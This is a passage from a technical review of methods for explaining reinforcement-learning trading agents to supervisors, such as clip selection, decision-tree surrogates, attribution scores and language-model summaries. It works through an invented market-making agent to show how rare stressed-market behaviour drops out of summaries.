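For the example agent, state importance can be measured by the cost of a wrong action, which is €1 in calm markets, €10 in volatile ones and €500 in stressed ones. A gap of 50 states would leave room for only four clips in a day of 200 decisions, so suppose the firm sets both the clip length and the gap to 20 decisions. All five clips then come from the one stressed day, because its decisions outrank every calm or volatile one. The reader sees an agent that has withdrawn from the market, in clips drawn from 0.2% of the log, and none of the two-sided quoting that fills 490 of the 500 days.

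If the log contains no stressed day, all five clips come from volatile days and show one-sided quoting, as described in the firm's draft summary. A careful compliance officer who checks the draft against the clips will find that they support it.

The third case is the most worrying because the firm has the data. HIGHLIGHTS uses the agent's own action values, and an agent that has rarely encountered a stressed market may estimate these values badly in one. If the example agent estimates the gap at €5 instead of €500, every stressed decision ranks below every volatile one, and the summary omits the day even though it is in the log. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may fail to recognise states that people would consider important, and they suggest combining the judgements of several agents. A simpler remedy for a trading firm is to also rank episodes by the spread or by the quantity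 sold at market, neither of which depends on the agent's estimates.

The diversity variant does better on the full log, although the order of the days matters. Suppose it judges similarity by the spread, which is one tick in calm markets, two in volatile ones and five in stressed ones. If the log opens with calm days, the list fills with five calm clips, and the first volatile clip replaces one of them. The first stressed clip then replaces the volatile one, because its spread is the closest on the list. If another volatile day follows, a volatile clip replaces a calm one, and the summary shows all three behaviours. If none follows, the summary has no volatile clip and so omits one-sided quoting. A second pass through the log restores the volatile clip.

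### Which gap to measure

HIGHLIGHTS has another weakness for trading. It compares the best action with the worst, and an agent with many actions nearly always has a terrible one that it would never take. For example, a market maker can always sell its whole inventory at market. Amir and Amir mention the problem themselves, for games with far fewer actions than the 1,287 in Cheridito and Weiss's illustration.

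*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) compares the value of the best action with the average value of all actions. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses the gap in value between the best and second-best actions in Pac-Man, where several of the nine joystick actions are redundant. The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of states, as two invented states with four actions each show.

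| Measure | State A: values of €100, €99, €98 and −€400 | State B: values of €100, €50, €50 and €50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best minus worst | €500 | €50 |
| Best minus average | €125.75 | €37.50 |
| Best minus second best | €1 | €50 |

In state A the agent only has to avoid one absurd action, while in state B only one action is right. A supervisor would probably learn more from B, but only the last measure ranks it first. That measure fails for an agent with 1,287 actions, because moving one lot by one price level changes almost nothing, so the second-best action is always nearly as good as the best. The firm would have to group the actions before using the measure, for instance into quoting on both sides, quoting on one side, or withdrawing and selling.

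Huang and colleagues call states with a large gap between action values critical states. They also considered defining them as states in which the policy strongly prefers a few actions, but found action values more reliable. To avoid showing near-duplicates, they took 10,000 steps of behaviour, kept the most critical tenth, sorted it into ten clusters and showed the most critical state in each.

This works well for the example agent. The most critical tenth of its 100,000 decisions consists of all 200 stressed ones, all 1,800 volatile ones and 8,000 calm ones, so the clustering has examples of every behaviour to separate. It also works despite the bad estimate, since a stressed decision that the agent values at €5 still ranks above the calm ones. Whether the 200 stressed decisions get their own cluster depends on the features the clustering uses.

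Huang and colleagues ran two studies with online recruits. In the first, 72 people judged agents that played Pong, a simple tennis game. Most of them saw sets of critical states built to contain at most one error. People trusted the agent much less when a state showed it making a wrong move. When the set left out a whole kind of critical situation, their stated trust was about the same as with a correct set, though they showed a weak tendency to take control of the agent more often. Readers seem to react far more to a bad action they can see than to an omission, which is the kind of error in the draft summary of the example agent.

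In the second study, 60 people assessed two driving agents with similar crash rates, one of which still failed in some simple traffic situations. People who saw the critical states chose to take control from the worse agent significantly more often than from the better one, but people who saw random states or a minute of ordinary driving did not. People's stated trust in the two agents did not differ significantly.

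### Frequency, variety and reward

Choosing clips at random gives a fair picture of how the agent spends its time, since common situations come up most often. For the example agent, five random clips would have a 90% chance of all being calm and about a 1% chance of including any from the stressed day.

Sequeira and Gervasio tried to balance common and rare moments. They also selected moments when the agent was certain or uncertain what to do, moments it valued above or below everything that could follow, and sequences leading from a low point in value to a high one. They compared 11 combinations of these criteria in clips of the game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They designed three agents to play it: a good one, one that saw cars from too far away, and one penalised so heavily for drowning that it never crossed the river.

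No combination of clips gave the 77 people in the analysis a correct picture of all three agents. Clips of only good or only bad moments misled them. Combining frequent with infrequent situations worked well overall, and a single sequence from a low point to a high point did surprisingly well for its length. The summary with one clip of every kind did poorly and left people least confident, perhaps because half of it showed rare or uncertain moments, which made the agents look worse than they were.

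A search for infrequent situations would find the example agent's stressed day without using action values, but it would also find rare moments that do not matter, such as the first minute after a trading halt on a quiet day. A sensible compromise is to choose at least one clip from each kind of market, use importance only to choose between clips from the same kind of market, and print that market's share of decisions next to each clip (98% calm, 1.8% volatile, 0.2% stressed). Amir and Amir likewise recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they do not give a single event too much weight.

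Other selection rules fit supervision less well. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes methods that choose examples from which an observer could work out the agent's reward, but a trading firm already knows the reward. *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) ranks whole episodes by importance and closeness to the goal. In a moon-landing game, this measure picked successful landings from runs recorded during training, while the best-minus-worst gap alone picked runs that hit the time limit. But a supervisor is not looking for the agent's best episodes, and a fully trained agent's episodes differ little on this measure. Separate summaries are also not enough for comparing two versions of an agent, since *I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that HIGHLIGHTS can make very different agents look similar if they act alike in the important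 states.

Septon and colleagues added a breakdown of the reward, which clips lack. They trained agents that learn a separate action value for each part of the reward, such as speed and keeping to the right-hand lane. The agent chooses actions using the sum of these values, and a bar chart can show each value separately. In two studies, one with 127 people on a driving task and the other with 159 on Pac-Man, participants had to identify what each agent prioritised. The bars helped in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and combining it with the bars was no better overall than showing the bars with random states.

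Market making suits this approach because its reward is often divided into parts, such as the three in Cheridito and Weiss's formula. Three bars, one for each part, next to a clip of the stressed day could show a compliance officer whether the example agent sells because it expects prices to fall or because of the inventory penalty. The firm has to plan for this before training because the agent must learn the parts separately.

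### Letting readers search the log

Under all these rules, someone other than the reader decides what matters. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets readers ask for clips instead. The reader uses menus to describe how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. The system turns the description into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded behaviour for matches. In a test with 40 online recruits who had about ten minutes of training, roughly 90% chose the right answer on four of the six questions about such queries.

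A second test resembles the example agent's problem. A simulated car drove normally until a hidden trigger, such as being in a certain lane next to another car, switched it to a different policy. Eight graduate students looked for the trigger using queries, and five used a list of 40 HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. The students with queries did better, though the groups were very small. A trader could search the same way for every episode that starts with the agent's quotes in the book and ends without them, and then look at the spread in each.

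The system can only return recorded behaviour. If the log contains no stressed day, the trader's query returns nothing, and the trader may conclude that the agent never withdraws. When a search finds nothing, the system should show the range of markets searched.

### Showing a trading episode

A Pac-Man clip shows the state of the game directly. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) point out in *Why?* that this works only when the state has a physical layout, and that other states, such as a patient's health measurements, need charts of their values. Order books are in between, because prices at least have a natural order. In *The Role of Visual Analysis in the Regulation of Electronic Order Book Markets*, Paddrik, Haynes and colleagues (2014) describe how regulators could use visualisation to understand reconstructed order books and order flow.

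A clip of an agent should show, on one time axis, the order book with the agent's own orders marked, its holdings, its action and the outcome. The start of the example agent's stressed day, with invented quantities, could look like this.

| Decision | Spread | Lots at the best bid | Holdings | Action | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Last of the day before | 2 ticks | 60 | 40 lots | Offers 10 lots for sale, posts no buy order | No trade |
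| 1 | 5 ticks | 20 | 40 lots | Withdraws its offer, sells 20 lots at market | Uses up the whole best bid |
| 2 | 6 ticks | 10 | 20 lots | Sells 20 lots at market | Half at the best bid, half at lower prices |
| 3 | 8 ticks | 15 | None | Waits with no orders | No trade |

The agent has nothing left to sell after two decisions. HIGHLIGHTS would take five clips from this day, and the last four would probably show the agent doing nothing.

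Clips of a trading agent are harder to judge than clips of a game. A Pac-Man viewer sees the whole maze and the ghosts, and can tell after a short tutorial whether a turn was wise. A market clip cannot show what the other traders intend, and it rarely has room for all the agent's inputs, let alone its memory. Inaction is also harder to see, because an agent that stops quoting disappears from the order book, while a game character that stands still remains on screen. Sequeira and Gervasio noticed that viewers of game clips sometimes missed the moment a clip was meant to highlight, so they added fades around it. A trading clip needs at least a clear mark on the decision it was chosen to show.

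Outcomes are also less informative in trading than in Pac-Man. When a ghost catches Pac-Man, the player has usually made a mistake, but a sound trade can lose money within a minute and a reckless one can make money. Amir and Amir hid the score so that viewers would judge the behaviour itself, as did Sequeira and Gervasio. A firm could do the same by showing the trades and the prices obtained first, and the profit only afterwards. Even then, the table above shows only that the agent sold at a spread of five ticks and did not at two, so the reader has to guess what it would have done at three or four.

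## Reducing the policy to rules, trees or formulas

A rule such as "above three ticks, the agent withdraws and sells" is unambiguous, though it may be wrong. A firm can get such rules by training a small model, called a surrogate, to imitate the policy. Most tests of surrogates used games or simulated machines. A few used market data, and one of these reduced an order-book agent to a single line.

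### Copying the agent's actions

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains a small model on the log to predict the agent's action from the state.

The agent's log contains only states that the agent reached. If a simpler copy trained on that log then acts alone, one mistake can take it into a state the agent would have avoided. The log has no example for that state, so the copy will probably make another mistake. In the worst case, the total loss from these compounding errors grows with the square of the episode's length.

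A reader who uses a summary to predict several decisions ahead has the same problem. On the example agent's stressed day, the agent has no lots and no orders after two decisions. A reader who expects one-sided quoting will believe that it still holds most of its 40 lots and is offering some for sale, so every later prediction will start from the wrong holdings.

DAgger (dataset aggregation) reduces the problem by letting the copy act and recording what the original policy would have done in each state the copy reaches. It then adds these actions to the training data and fits the copy again. To use this method, the firm needs a working version of the policy and a simulator.

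### VIPER

DAgger treats all mistakes alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, took their cost into account. Their method, VIPER, produces a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the state and gives an action at the end of each path. These end points are the tree's leaves. VIPER works as follows:

1. Run the trained policy for some episodes and record each state with the policy's action.
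2. Give each recorded state a weight equal to what the worst action would cost there.
3. Draw a new sample from the records, in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
4. Let the tree act for some episodes, label each state it reaches with the action the original policy would have taken, and add these states to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then keep the tree that does best in a separate test.

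The weight of a state $s$ is

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from that state if it follows its own policy. When the agent always takes the action it values most, this weight equals the state importance that HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick clips. For policies without action values, Bastani and colleagues substituted the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each action.

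They also proved that a copy can match the agent's actions more often than another copy and still perform worse. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of states, walks left until just before the end, then turns down and collects a reward. A copy that always goes left differs from the agent only at the turn, but it gets no reward. A copy that always goes right differs from the agent almost everywhere, but it reaches a nearly equal reward at the other end. Weighting each mistake by the reward it loses selects this second copy, whereas counting mistakes selects the first.

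That verdict is correct if the copy will be used to play. But "always goes right" would be a false description of an agent that goes left, so a supervisor cannot judge a surrogate by its earnings alone.

In the video game Pong, the original network and a VIPER tree with 769 nodes both achieved a perfect score. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. But even the smaller tree has 385 leaves, and a risk controller with a few minutes for each agent will not read 385 rules. Balancing a pole on a cart took three nodes, while controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757. Some of this size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. Some policies, however, do not fit a tree well, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that trees extracted from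 them perform poorly.

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees because a computer can prove properties of them, and they meant the tree to replace the network. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but their checking program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault. If a firm keeps trading with the network but shows the regulator the tree, the faults and guarantees it reports may not apply to the network.

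### Two leaves for the example agent

Suppose the example agent's firm allows the tree only two leaves, and therefore one split. The tree splits on the spread, which is one tick in calm markets, two in volatile ones and five in stressed ones. Getting every decision wrong would cost €98,000 in calm markets, €18,000 in volatile ones and €100,000 in stressed ones, or €216,000 in all. The table compares the three best trees.

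| What the tree says | Wrong decisions | Share of all decisions | Cost of the errors | Share of total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quotes both sides at one tick, one side above that | 200 stressed | 0.2% | €100,000 | 46.3% |
| Quotes both sides at one tick, withdraws and sells above that | 1,800 volatile | 1.8% | €18,000 | 8.3% |
| Quotes both sides up to two ticks, withdraws and sells above that | 1,800 volatile | 1.8% | €18,000 | 8.3% |

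Behavioural cloning picks the tree in the top row, which is 99.8% accurate but wrong about the whole stressed day. The firm's draft summary is this same tree put into words.

Weighting by cost rules that tree out and leaves a tie between the other two. Both describe the stressed day correctly but misstate the nine volatile days, in opposite directions. The tree in the middle row shows the agent dumping its holdings on ten days instead of one, which would alarm a risk controller for no reason. The tree in the bottom row shows it quoting on both sides on 499 days instead of 490, so a compliance officer might wrongly conclude that it meets its agreement with the venue. The firm can avoid both mistakes by allowing a third leaf. The tree then shows the agent quoting both sides at one tick, quoting one side at two, and withdrawing and selling at five. This is correct for every decision in the log,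 and the tree is hardly longer to read.

The weights, like HIGHLIGHTS, depend on the agent's own estimates. If the agent estimates that a mistake on a stressed decision costs €5 instead of €500, the tree in the top row wins again, with a weighted error of 0.9%. The 200 stressed decisions outweigh the 1,800 volatile ones only if the estimate exceeds €90 a decision.

The weights also reflect only how much a decision affects the agent's own reward, whereas a regulator cares about the effect on everyone else. If an agent posts misleading orders when they make little difference to its reward, VIPER gives those decisions almost no weight. A firm could add its own weights, for example based on the quantity the agent sells relative to the depth of the order book.

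Tree-fitting programs usually place a threshold halfway between the nearest recorded values, which here means a spread of 3.5 ticks. The tree would therefore show the agent withdrawing at four ticks, when it actually waits until five. The firm can discover this error by testing the policy on invented states with spreads of three and four ticks. The rest of each invented state must also be plausible, because a policy's response to a wide spread in an otherwise calm book may reveal little about how it behaves in real markets.

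### Keeping the rare branches

In practice, trees start out with far more than three leaves and need pruning. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, trained trees with up to 1,024 leaves to imitate networks on ten control tasks. One of their pruning methods removes the least-used branches. Because some rarely used branches were crucial, the method re-runs the tree after each cut and undoes the cut if the reward has fallen too far.

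In a moon-landing task, the full tree earned 90% of the network's reward. A version with 126 leaves earned 62%, but one with 32 leaves earned 78%, so a smaller tree does not always perform worse. Ringer and Tokic measured readability only by the number of leaves and did not test the trees on readers.

The example agent's stressed branch would be the first candidate for removal, because it handles one decision in 500. Only a re-run that includes a stressed day can protect the branch. If the firm simulates 100 days and each has a 1 in 500 chance of being stressed, there is an 82% chance that none is, in which case the method will remove the branch without any loss of reward in the re-run.

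*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that starts with a few short, broad rules and makes them longer. It compares the rules with the policy's actions, then refits each rule using the states where the two differ. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid of 400 squares to the top right corner. The first version had two rules, which were to go right and, at the right-hand edge, to go up. It left out a detour the agent had learned to take around a patch of mud near the centre. The refined version had seven rules and included the detour. In a Mario game, seven of the first ten rules were about jumping, which was too much emphasis because the character also has to move right to finish a level. The refined rules scored about as well as the original agent over 50 episodes.

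The refined rules appear under the broad rule they correct, so a reader sees the general behaviour first and then its exceptions. This layout suits a supervisor, provided the firm does not treat the exceptions as optional reading. For the example agent, the withdrawal at five ticks is an exception that applies to only 0.2% of decisions, but it is what all four readers most need to know.

The method keeps its lists short partly by letting a rule name whichever action makes the list simpler when the policy gives two actions similar probabilities. This is harmless on a grid, where going up and going right often lead to the goal equally fast. In a market, two orders may be worth the same to the agent but affect other traders very differently, so a firm should treat actions as interchangeable only if they look alike to outside observers.

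### A one-line rule from an order book

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* applies a surrogate to trading. Its method, EXPLAIN, needs only one batch of recorded episodes, as long as they include the value of every action, so a firm can use it even after it has stopped running the policy. The surrogate is linear. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to score each action, and turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights, written $\theta$, to make the following quantity as large as possible:

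$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_E,\ a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(s,a)\big]-\eta\sum_{s}\sum_{a}\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\pi_E(a\mid s)\big)^2$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the original policy and $\pi_\theta$ the surrogate. The advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, is how much better or worse an action is than following the original policy. The left-hand term therefore favours surrogates that avoid damaging mistakes in the states the original policy visits. The right-hand term penalises every difference in behaviour, however harmless, and $\eta$ sets the balance between them. The researchers derived both terms from a lower bound on the surrogate's performance relative to the original.

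If a surrogate of the example agent gives the wrong action a probability of 10%, the squared differences add up to 0.02 in any market, but the expected advantage falls by €0.10 in a calm market and €50 in a stressed one. Training therefore gives the most weight to decisions in stressed markets. The penalty for differences also guards against surrogates like "always goes right", which earn nearly as much as the agent but act differently.

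The researchers first tried EXPLAIN on two control tasks. The first was to balance a pole by choosing from 100 possible actions, many of them equivalent, and the advantage term raised the average reward and made it steadier. The second was to rock a car out of a valley, and imitation alone was enough because small mistakes in that task do little harm.

For the trading test, they used an agent that estimates the value of each action with a large collection of decision trees. A standard ranking of its inputs was little help, because most of them scored highly. The linear surrogate earned a satisfactory profit compared with the original, and two inputs dominated its weights: the quantities at the best bid and at the best ask, with similar weights of opposite sign. The researchers read off this rule:

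$$\pi(s)=\begin{cases}\text{long} & \text{if the best bid size exceeds the best ask size}\\ \text{short} & \text{if the best ask size exceeds the best bid size}\end{cases}$$

Long means buying one unit, and short means selling one unit the agent does not own. The logic is that a surplus of waiting buyers suggests the price will rise. A compliance officer can see from this line that the agent relies on displayed quantities. Anyone can inflate these with orders they intend to cancel, so spoofing may easily fool the agent.

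The researchers also call the rule profitable without trading costs, but they never tested it with costs. Going from long to short means selling two units. If the spread is one tick, each unit sells for half a tick below the mid-price, so every reversal costs a full tick. Reversals could be frequent, because the larger quantity can switch sides of the book very often. The agent could also hold no position, but the researchers left this action out of their plots as irrelevant without costs. An agent trained with costs would presumably spend much of its time out of the market, and a supervisor would want to know when it trades.

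The rule also treats two lots against one in a nearly empty book exactly like 2,000 against 1,000. It omits the spread, so a reader would expect the agent to trade in a stressed market just as it does in a calm one. The original agent may behave differently, because it used many more inputs and could combine them, for instance by acting on an imbalance only when the spread is narrow. A linear surrogate cannot express such a combination unless someone supplies it as an input. Similar profits do not show that the rule and the agent behave alike, because two policies can earn similar amounts through different trades.

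Formulas can do more than compare two quantities. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) trained agents to hedge call options on the S&P 500 share index. A call gains value when the index rises, so its holder can offset the risk by selling some of the index short. The Black-Scholes formula gives the standard amount to sell, but the trained agents usually sold less. This often helped because when the index falls, the volatility implied by option prices tends to rise, which supports the price of the call.

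Zernikov then used symbolic regression, a search for a compact formula that reproduces an agent's behaviour, and traded with the resulting formulas on data the agents had not trained on. The formulas kept much of the agents' advantage over Black-Scholes and sometimes increased it. They also shared the agents' weakness in difficult markets. The smaller hedge led to losses on bad days in 2022, and in 2023 it could make the results more variable. These tests also left out trading costs.

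"Sells somewhat less of the index than Black-Scholes" is a good summary for an options trader, who already knows the benchmark. But a reader can't tell from the formula in which years it fails, so even a readable rule needs a note on the markets in which it was tested.

### Showing what comes next

A tree gives the action in each state, but the trader in charge also wants to know what the agent will do next. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) proposes a diagram for this, called an abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, labelled with the action the agent takes in them, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

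The method first sorts recorded states by the agent's action. It then splits each group on the feature that makes the most difference to the expected future reward, and keeps splitting until no remaining feature makes much difference. Finally, it counts how often the agent moved between groups.

For the example agent's stressed day, the graph would lead from "offers lots on one side" to "sells at market" and then to "waits with no orders". A trader who sees the quotes vanish could follow the arrows and expect the sales. The probabilities are less reliable. The day before the stressed day was volatile, so if each arrow covers one day, the arrow from volatile to stressed markets has a probability of 1 in 9, and no arrow leads from calm to stressed markets. Both results rest on a single event, and a trader could easily take the missing arrow to mean that a calm market cannot become stressed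 the next day.

Topin and Veloso tested their graphs only on an invented production task, in which an agent makes an item from components. With records of 10% of the possible states, the graphs identified which features mattered in a state with more than 93% accuracy. They predicted future actions correctly when each action always had the same outcome in a given state. When outcomes were partly random, accuracy fell steadily for actions further ahead, because the graphs are built on the assumption that the next group depends only on the current one. The graphs stayed small even when the task had about a billion states.

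The method works on yes-or-no features, which suits components the agent either has or lacks. A trading firm would have to turn the spread into questions such as "is it at least five ticks?", and so would decide in advance which thresholds the graph can show.

### Scoring the inputs

Much of the work on explaining portfolio agents, which decide how to divide money among shares, produces attribution scores instead of rules. These scores estimate how much each input contributed to an output. In *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy*, de la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2024) applied three attribution methods to an agent that traded five shares using 20 prices as inputs. Feature importance ranks the inputs over the whole trading period, SHAP divides one output into contributions from each input, and LIME fits a simple model to the agent's behaviour around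 one decision.

Apple's closing price was the most important input overall. In one case, the previous day's opening price of Alibaba had increased the share of money in Apple. The researchers imagine an investor who remembers good news about Alibaba that day and concludes that the agent understands how technology companies are connected. The score shows only that one number raised the other. The investor adds the explanation, and would probably have found another if Alibaba's price had lowered Apple's share instead. The researchers did not test the explanations on real investors, but suggest doing so in future work.

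Guan and Liu (2021), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, studied agents that traded the 30 shares of the Dow Jones index. They used integrated gradients to score four technical indicators calculated from past prices. This method adds up how the output changes as an input moves from zero to its actual value. They then compared the scores with a benchmark, the weights of a linear model that knew the actual returns in advance.

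The better agent returned 35% a year, against 31.2% for the index, and its scores had the closest match with the benchmark averaged over 20 days. The average correlation was only 0.09, though statistically distinguishable from zero, and each correlation compared just four pairs of numbers. A match this weak cannot explain much of the agent's success. Even a strong match would show only that the agent relied on useful inputs, not what it does with them.

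Scores can show a supervisor that an agent depends heavily on one data feed, which matters if the feed fails, or that it uses an input the firm meant to exclude. They do not give thresholds, and an average over all decisions can hide inputs that matter only in rare conditions. A common way to score an input is to shuffle its values at random among the recorded decisions and count how often the agent's action changes. Suppose the example agent's behaviour depends only on the spread. Shuffling the spread would change its action in 3.9% of decisions, because nearly every decision made in a calm market would receive the spread from another such decision. A compliance officer who saw a score of 3.9% would be unlikely to guess that the spread decides whether the agent leaves the market.

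### Trading with a readable policy

All these methods describe a policy that the network still runs. A firm could instead trade with a model that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in a 2019 article about high-stakes decisions. Rudin argued that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Rudin also disputed that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs.

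*Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (Vyetrenko and Xu, 2019) reduces a policy for order execution to a decision tree. At each step, the agent either places a limit order and waits or trades immediately at market. Vyetrenko and Xu divided each input into a few ranges and trained a table with one action for every combination. In their illustration, four inputs are split into two, two, three and four ranges, which gives a table of 48 rows. A standard algorithm then turns the table into a decision tree. Because the policy is itself a table, the tree doesn't have to approximate a neural network.

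Their simulator replayed historical futures data and moved the price against the agent when its trade was large relative to the quantity available. A single setting controlled the agent's risk tolerance, from always waiting, which was cheap on average but unpredictable, to always trading at once. Compared with a conventional strategy, the tree they chose cut execution costs by 32% and raised the standard deviation of those costs by 27%. They left the comparison with neural networks to future work, so the test does not show how much performance, if any, was lost by using a readable tree.

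Vyetrenko and Xu set the ranges so that each contained a similar number of training samples. This can group rare market conditions with common ones, which a supervisor could miss. If the example agent's firm divided its 100,000 decisions by spread into four ranges of 25,000, all 2,000 volatile and stressed decisions would share the top range with 23,000 calm ones, and the agent would have to treat them all alike. Its tree would accurately describe an agent that cannot react to stress. To avoid this, the firm would need to set ranges for rare markets by hand.

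Another option is to train a trait into the agent. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, added a penalty to the training objective that grows as the agent's actions depart from a fixed mix chosen in advance. In a test on a 36-square grid, the mix was no left turns, 60% straight moves and 40% right turns. The agent learned to reach destinations on its left by making a series of right turns. Anyone can understand "this agent does not turn left", and the firm knows it before training ends. Maree and Omlin plan to use the method for customers' investment portfolios but have not yet tested it there. The preferred mix is the same in every state, which would be awkward for a market maker. A penalty for departing from two-sided quoting would also discourage the example agent from withdrawing in a stressed market, though the agent might still withdraw if the expected loss from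 staying were large enough.

The usual objection to readable policies is that they earn less, but the evidence varies by task. In Ringer and Tokic's tests, a tree with up to 1,024 leaves earned 56% of the network's reward on a simulated running task and 46% on a walking task. It matched the network on several simpler tasks and beat it on one moon-landing task, possibly because the network had overfitted. At Hudson River Trading, the interns' hand-written rule earned less than every learned agent. But Vyetrenko and Xu point out that order-book data are noisy, so a model with less freedom may be less prone to overfitting. Zernikov's formulas kept much of the networks' gains. A tree that a firm trained directly may also earn more than one that imitates a network.

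A firm can test whether a surrogate could replace its own agent's network by running the surrogate as a trader in the same simulator. If the surrogate earns nearly as much as the network, including on stressed days, the firm has little reason to keep the network. The three-leaf tree would pass this test for the example agent, though few real policies are so simple.

As a compromise, the Dutch firms in the AFM's 2022 survey used learned price predictions but hard-coded the trading instructions. The predictions remain hard to explain, but a compliance officer can look up a hard-coded rule, such as one that withdraws all quotes at a spread of five ticks.

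## Writing the summary in words

Few traders or compliance officers will work from a decision tree, so someone has to turn the rules into sentences. A language model can do that, or it can write the account directly from the log. Researchers have tested these accounts on small games, control tasks and a simulated phone network. The evidence from trading covers a different case, in which a language model makes the trades and reports on them itself.

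### How SySLLM writes a summary

*From Actions to Words* introduces a method called SySLLM, which works in five steps:

1. Simple programs called captioners describe each state and each action in words. A caption might state that the agent faces a locked door and has a key to its left.
2. The agent plays a number of episodes, and the method stores the captions in a text log with the rewards and episode numbers.
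3. A language model (GPT-4 Turbo in the tests) receives the log, a description of the task and instructions for a concise summary.
4. If the log is too long for the model, the method splits it into parts, has the model summarise each part, and then has it summarise the summaries.
5. The model writes several candidate summaries, and the method picks one of them.

To pick one, the method converts each candidate $T_i$ into an embedding $\phi(T_i)$, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then finds the average of the $K$ embeddings and each candidate's distance from it:

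$$c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi(T_i),\qquad d_i=\lVert\phi(T_i)-c\rVert$$

The final summary is the candidate whose distance from the average ranks in the middle. An early version of the paper used ten candidates and chose the fifth closest. The researchers wanted a compromise because they found that candidates near the average tend to be general and distant ones more specific.

One test agent had to fetch a key and open a door. According to its summary, the agent turns towards the nearest key or door and usually finishes in 15 to 25 steps. This matches its record of an average of 20 steps and a 93% success rate.

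*From Actions to Words* prints the full text of that summary in an appendix to the early version, and it also contains two errors. The summary describes 70 episodes, although the log held 50. The prompt gave 70 as the maximum number of steps in an episode, so the language model probably confused the two. The model also inferred that the agent had a limited range of vision and must approach distant objects to detect them, but this agent could see every square in front of it. The researchers had trained a second, short-sighted agent for comparison, and its summary makes almost the same point about vision. In both cases, the prompt had told the language model to work out the agent's field of vision.

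### What experts and readers made of the prose

To check the summaries, the researchers recruited six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. For each agent, three of the students watched a video of about two minutes and each wrote a summary under the same instructions as the language model. The researchers then split all the summaries into single points and scored a full match between two points as 1 and a partial match as 0.5.

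SySLLM's summaries covered an average of 84.0% of the experts' points (recall) over eight agents, and the experts accepted an average of 83.9% of SySLLM's points (precision). Recall was lowest, at 68.7%, for the agent with the key and the door. All the experts who judged one maze agent rejected the summary's claim that the agent frequently checks for walls.

These are good scores, but an expert who has watched two minutes of video cannot confirm rare behaviour. Suppose experts watch the example agent on one calm day and one volatile day. They will list two-sided and one-sided quoting, and the firm's draft summary will score 1.0 on both precision and recall. A better summary, which adds that the agent withdraws in stressed markets, would still have a recall of 1.0, but its precision would fall to 0.67 if the experts rejected the behaviour they had not seen.

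The researchers also ran an online study and analysed responses from 192 people. Participants watched a two-minute video of an agent, then rated a SySLLM summary and a set of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of the same agent. The written summary scored higher than the clips on all eight scales, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% of participants preferred it.

In a second task, each participant received only prose or only clips and had to pick out the agent being summarised from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, but the prose group did not do significantly better than the clip group for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, the prose group was significantly more confident in its choices.

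That combination should worry a firm that plans to choose its summary format by asking staff which they like. Participants rated completeness and accuracy against the video they had watched, so they could not penalise a summary for omitting something the video did not show. One participant wrote that the agent seemed to turn at random corners and that the summary explained why. But the language model was given only captions, actions and rewards, so any reasons in its summary were guesses. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people preferred text to graphics whatever their expertise, and in which text could also make them rely too much on AI.

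Picking an agent out of three is also easier than a supervisor's task, especially as one of the agents acted at random. The researchers did not ask anyone to predict what an agent would do in a new situation. All their agents operated in small grid worlds or in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and none of them traded. The trained agent's episodes in Crafter lasted about 235 steps.

### Where a rare behaviour can drop out

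The grid worlds contain a few objects and the agent has about six actions, so the captioners had little to leave out. An order book contains so many prices and quantities that whoever writes the captioner has to decide which ones matter. Suppose the example agent's captioner calls a spread of one tick "narrow" and anything larger "wide". The log then contains 2,000 decisions with a wide spread, and in 1,800 of them the agent quotes on one side. A language model could reasonably report that the agent quotes on one side when the spread is wide, and dismiss the other 10% as random variation. Its input would not distinguish a two-tick spread from a five-tick spread.

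Describing actions precisely is just as important, so captions should include the spread in ticks, the type of order and its size. Only two of the example agent's 100,000 decisions are sales at market, and they are the first two on its stressed day. If the captioner writes "sells" for both market orders and resting offers, those two sales look like the one-sided quoting on volatile days.

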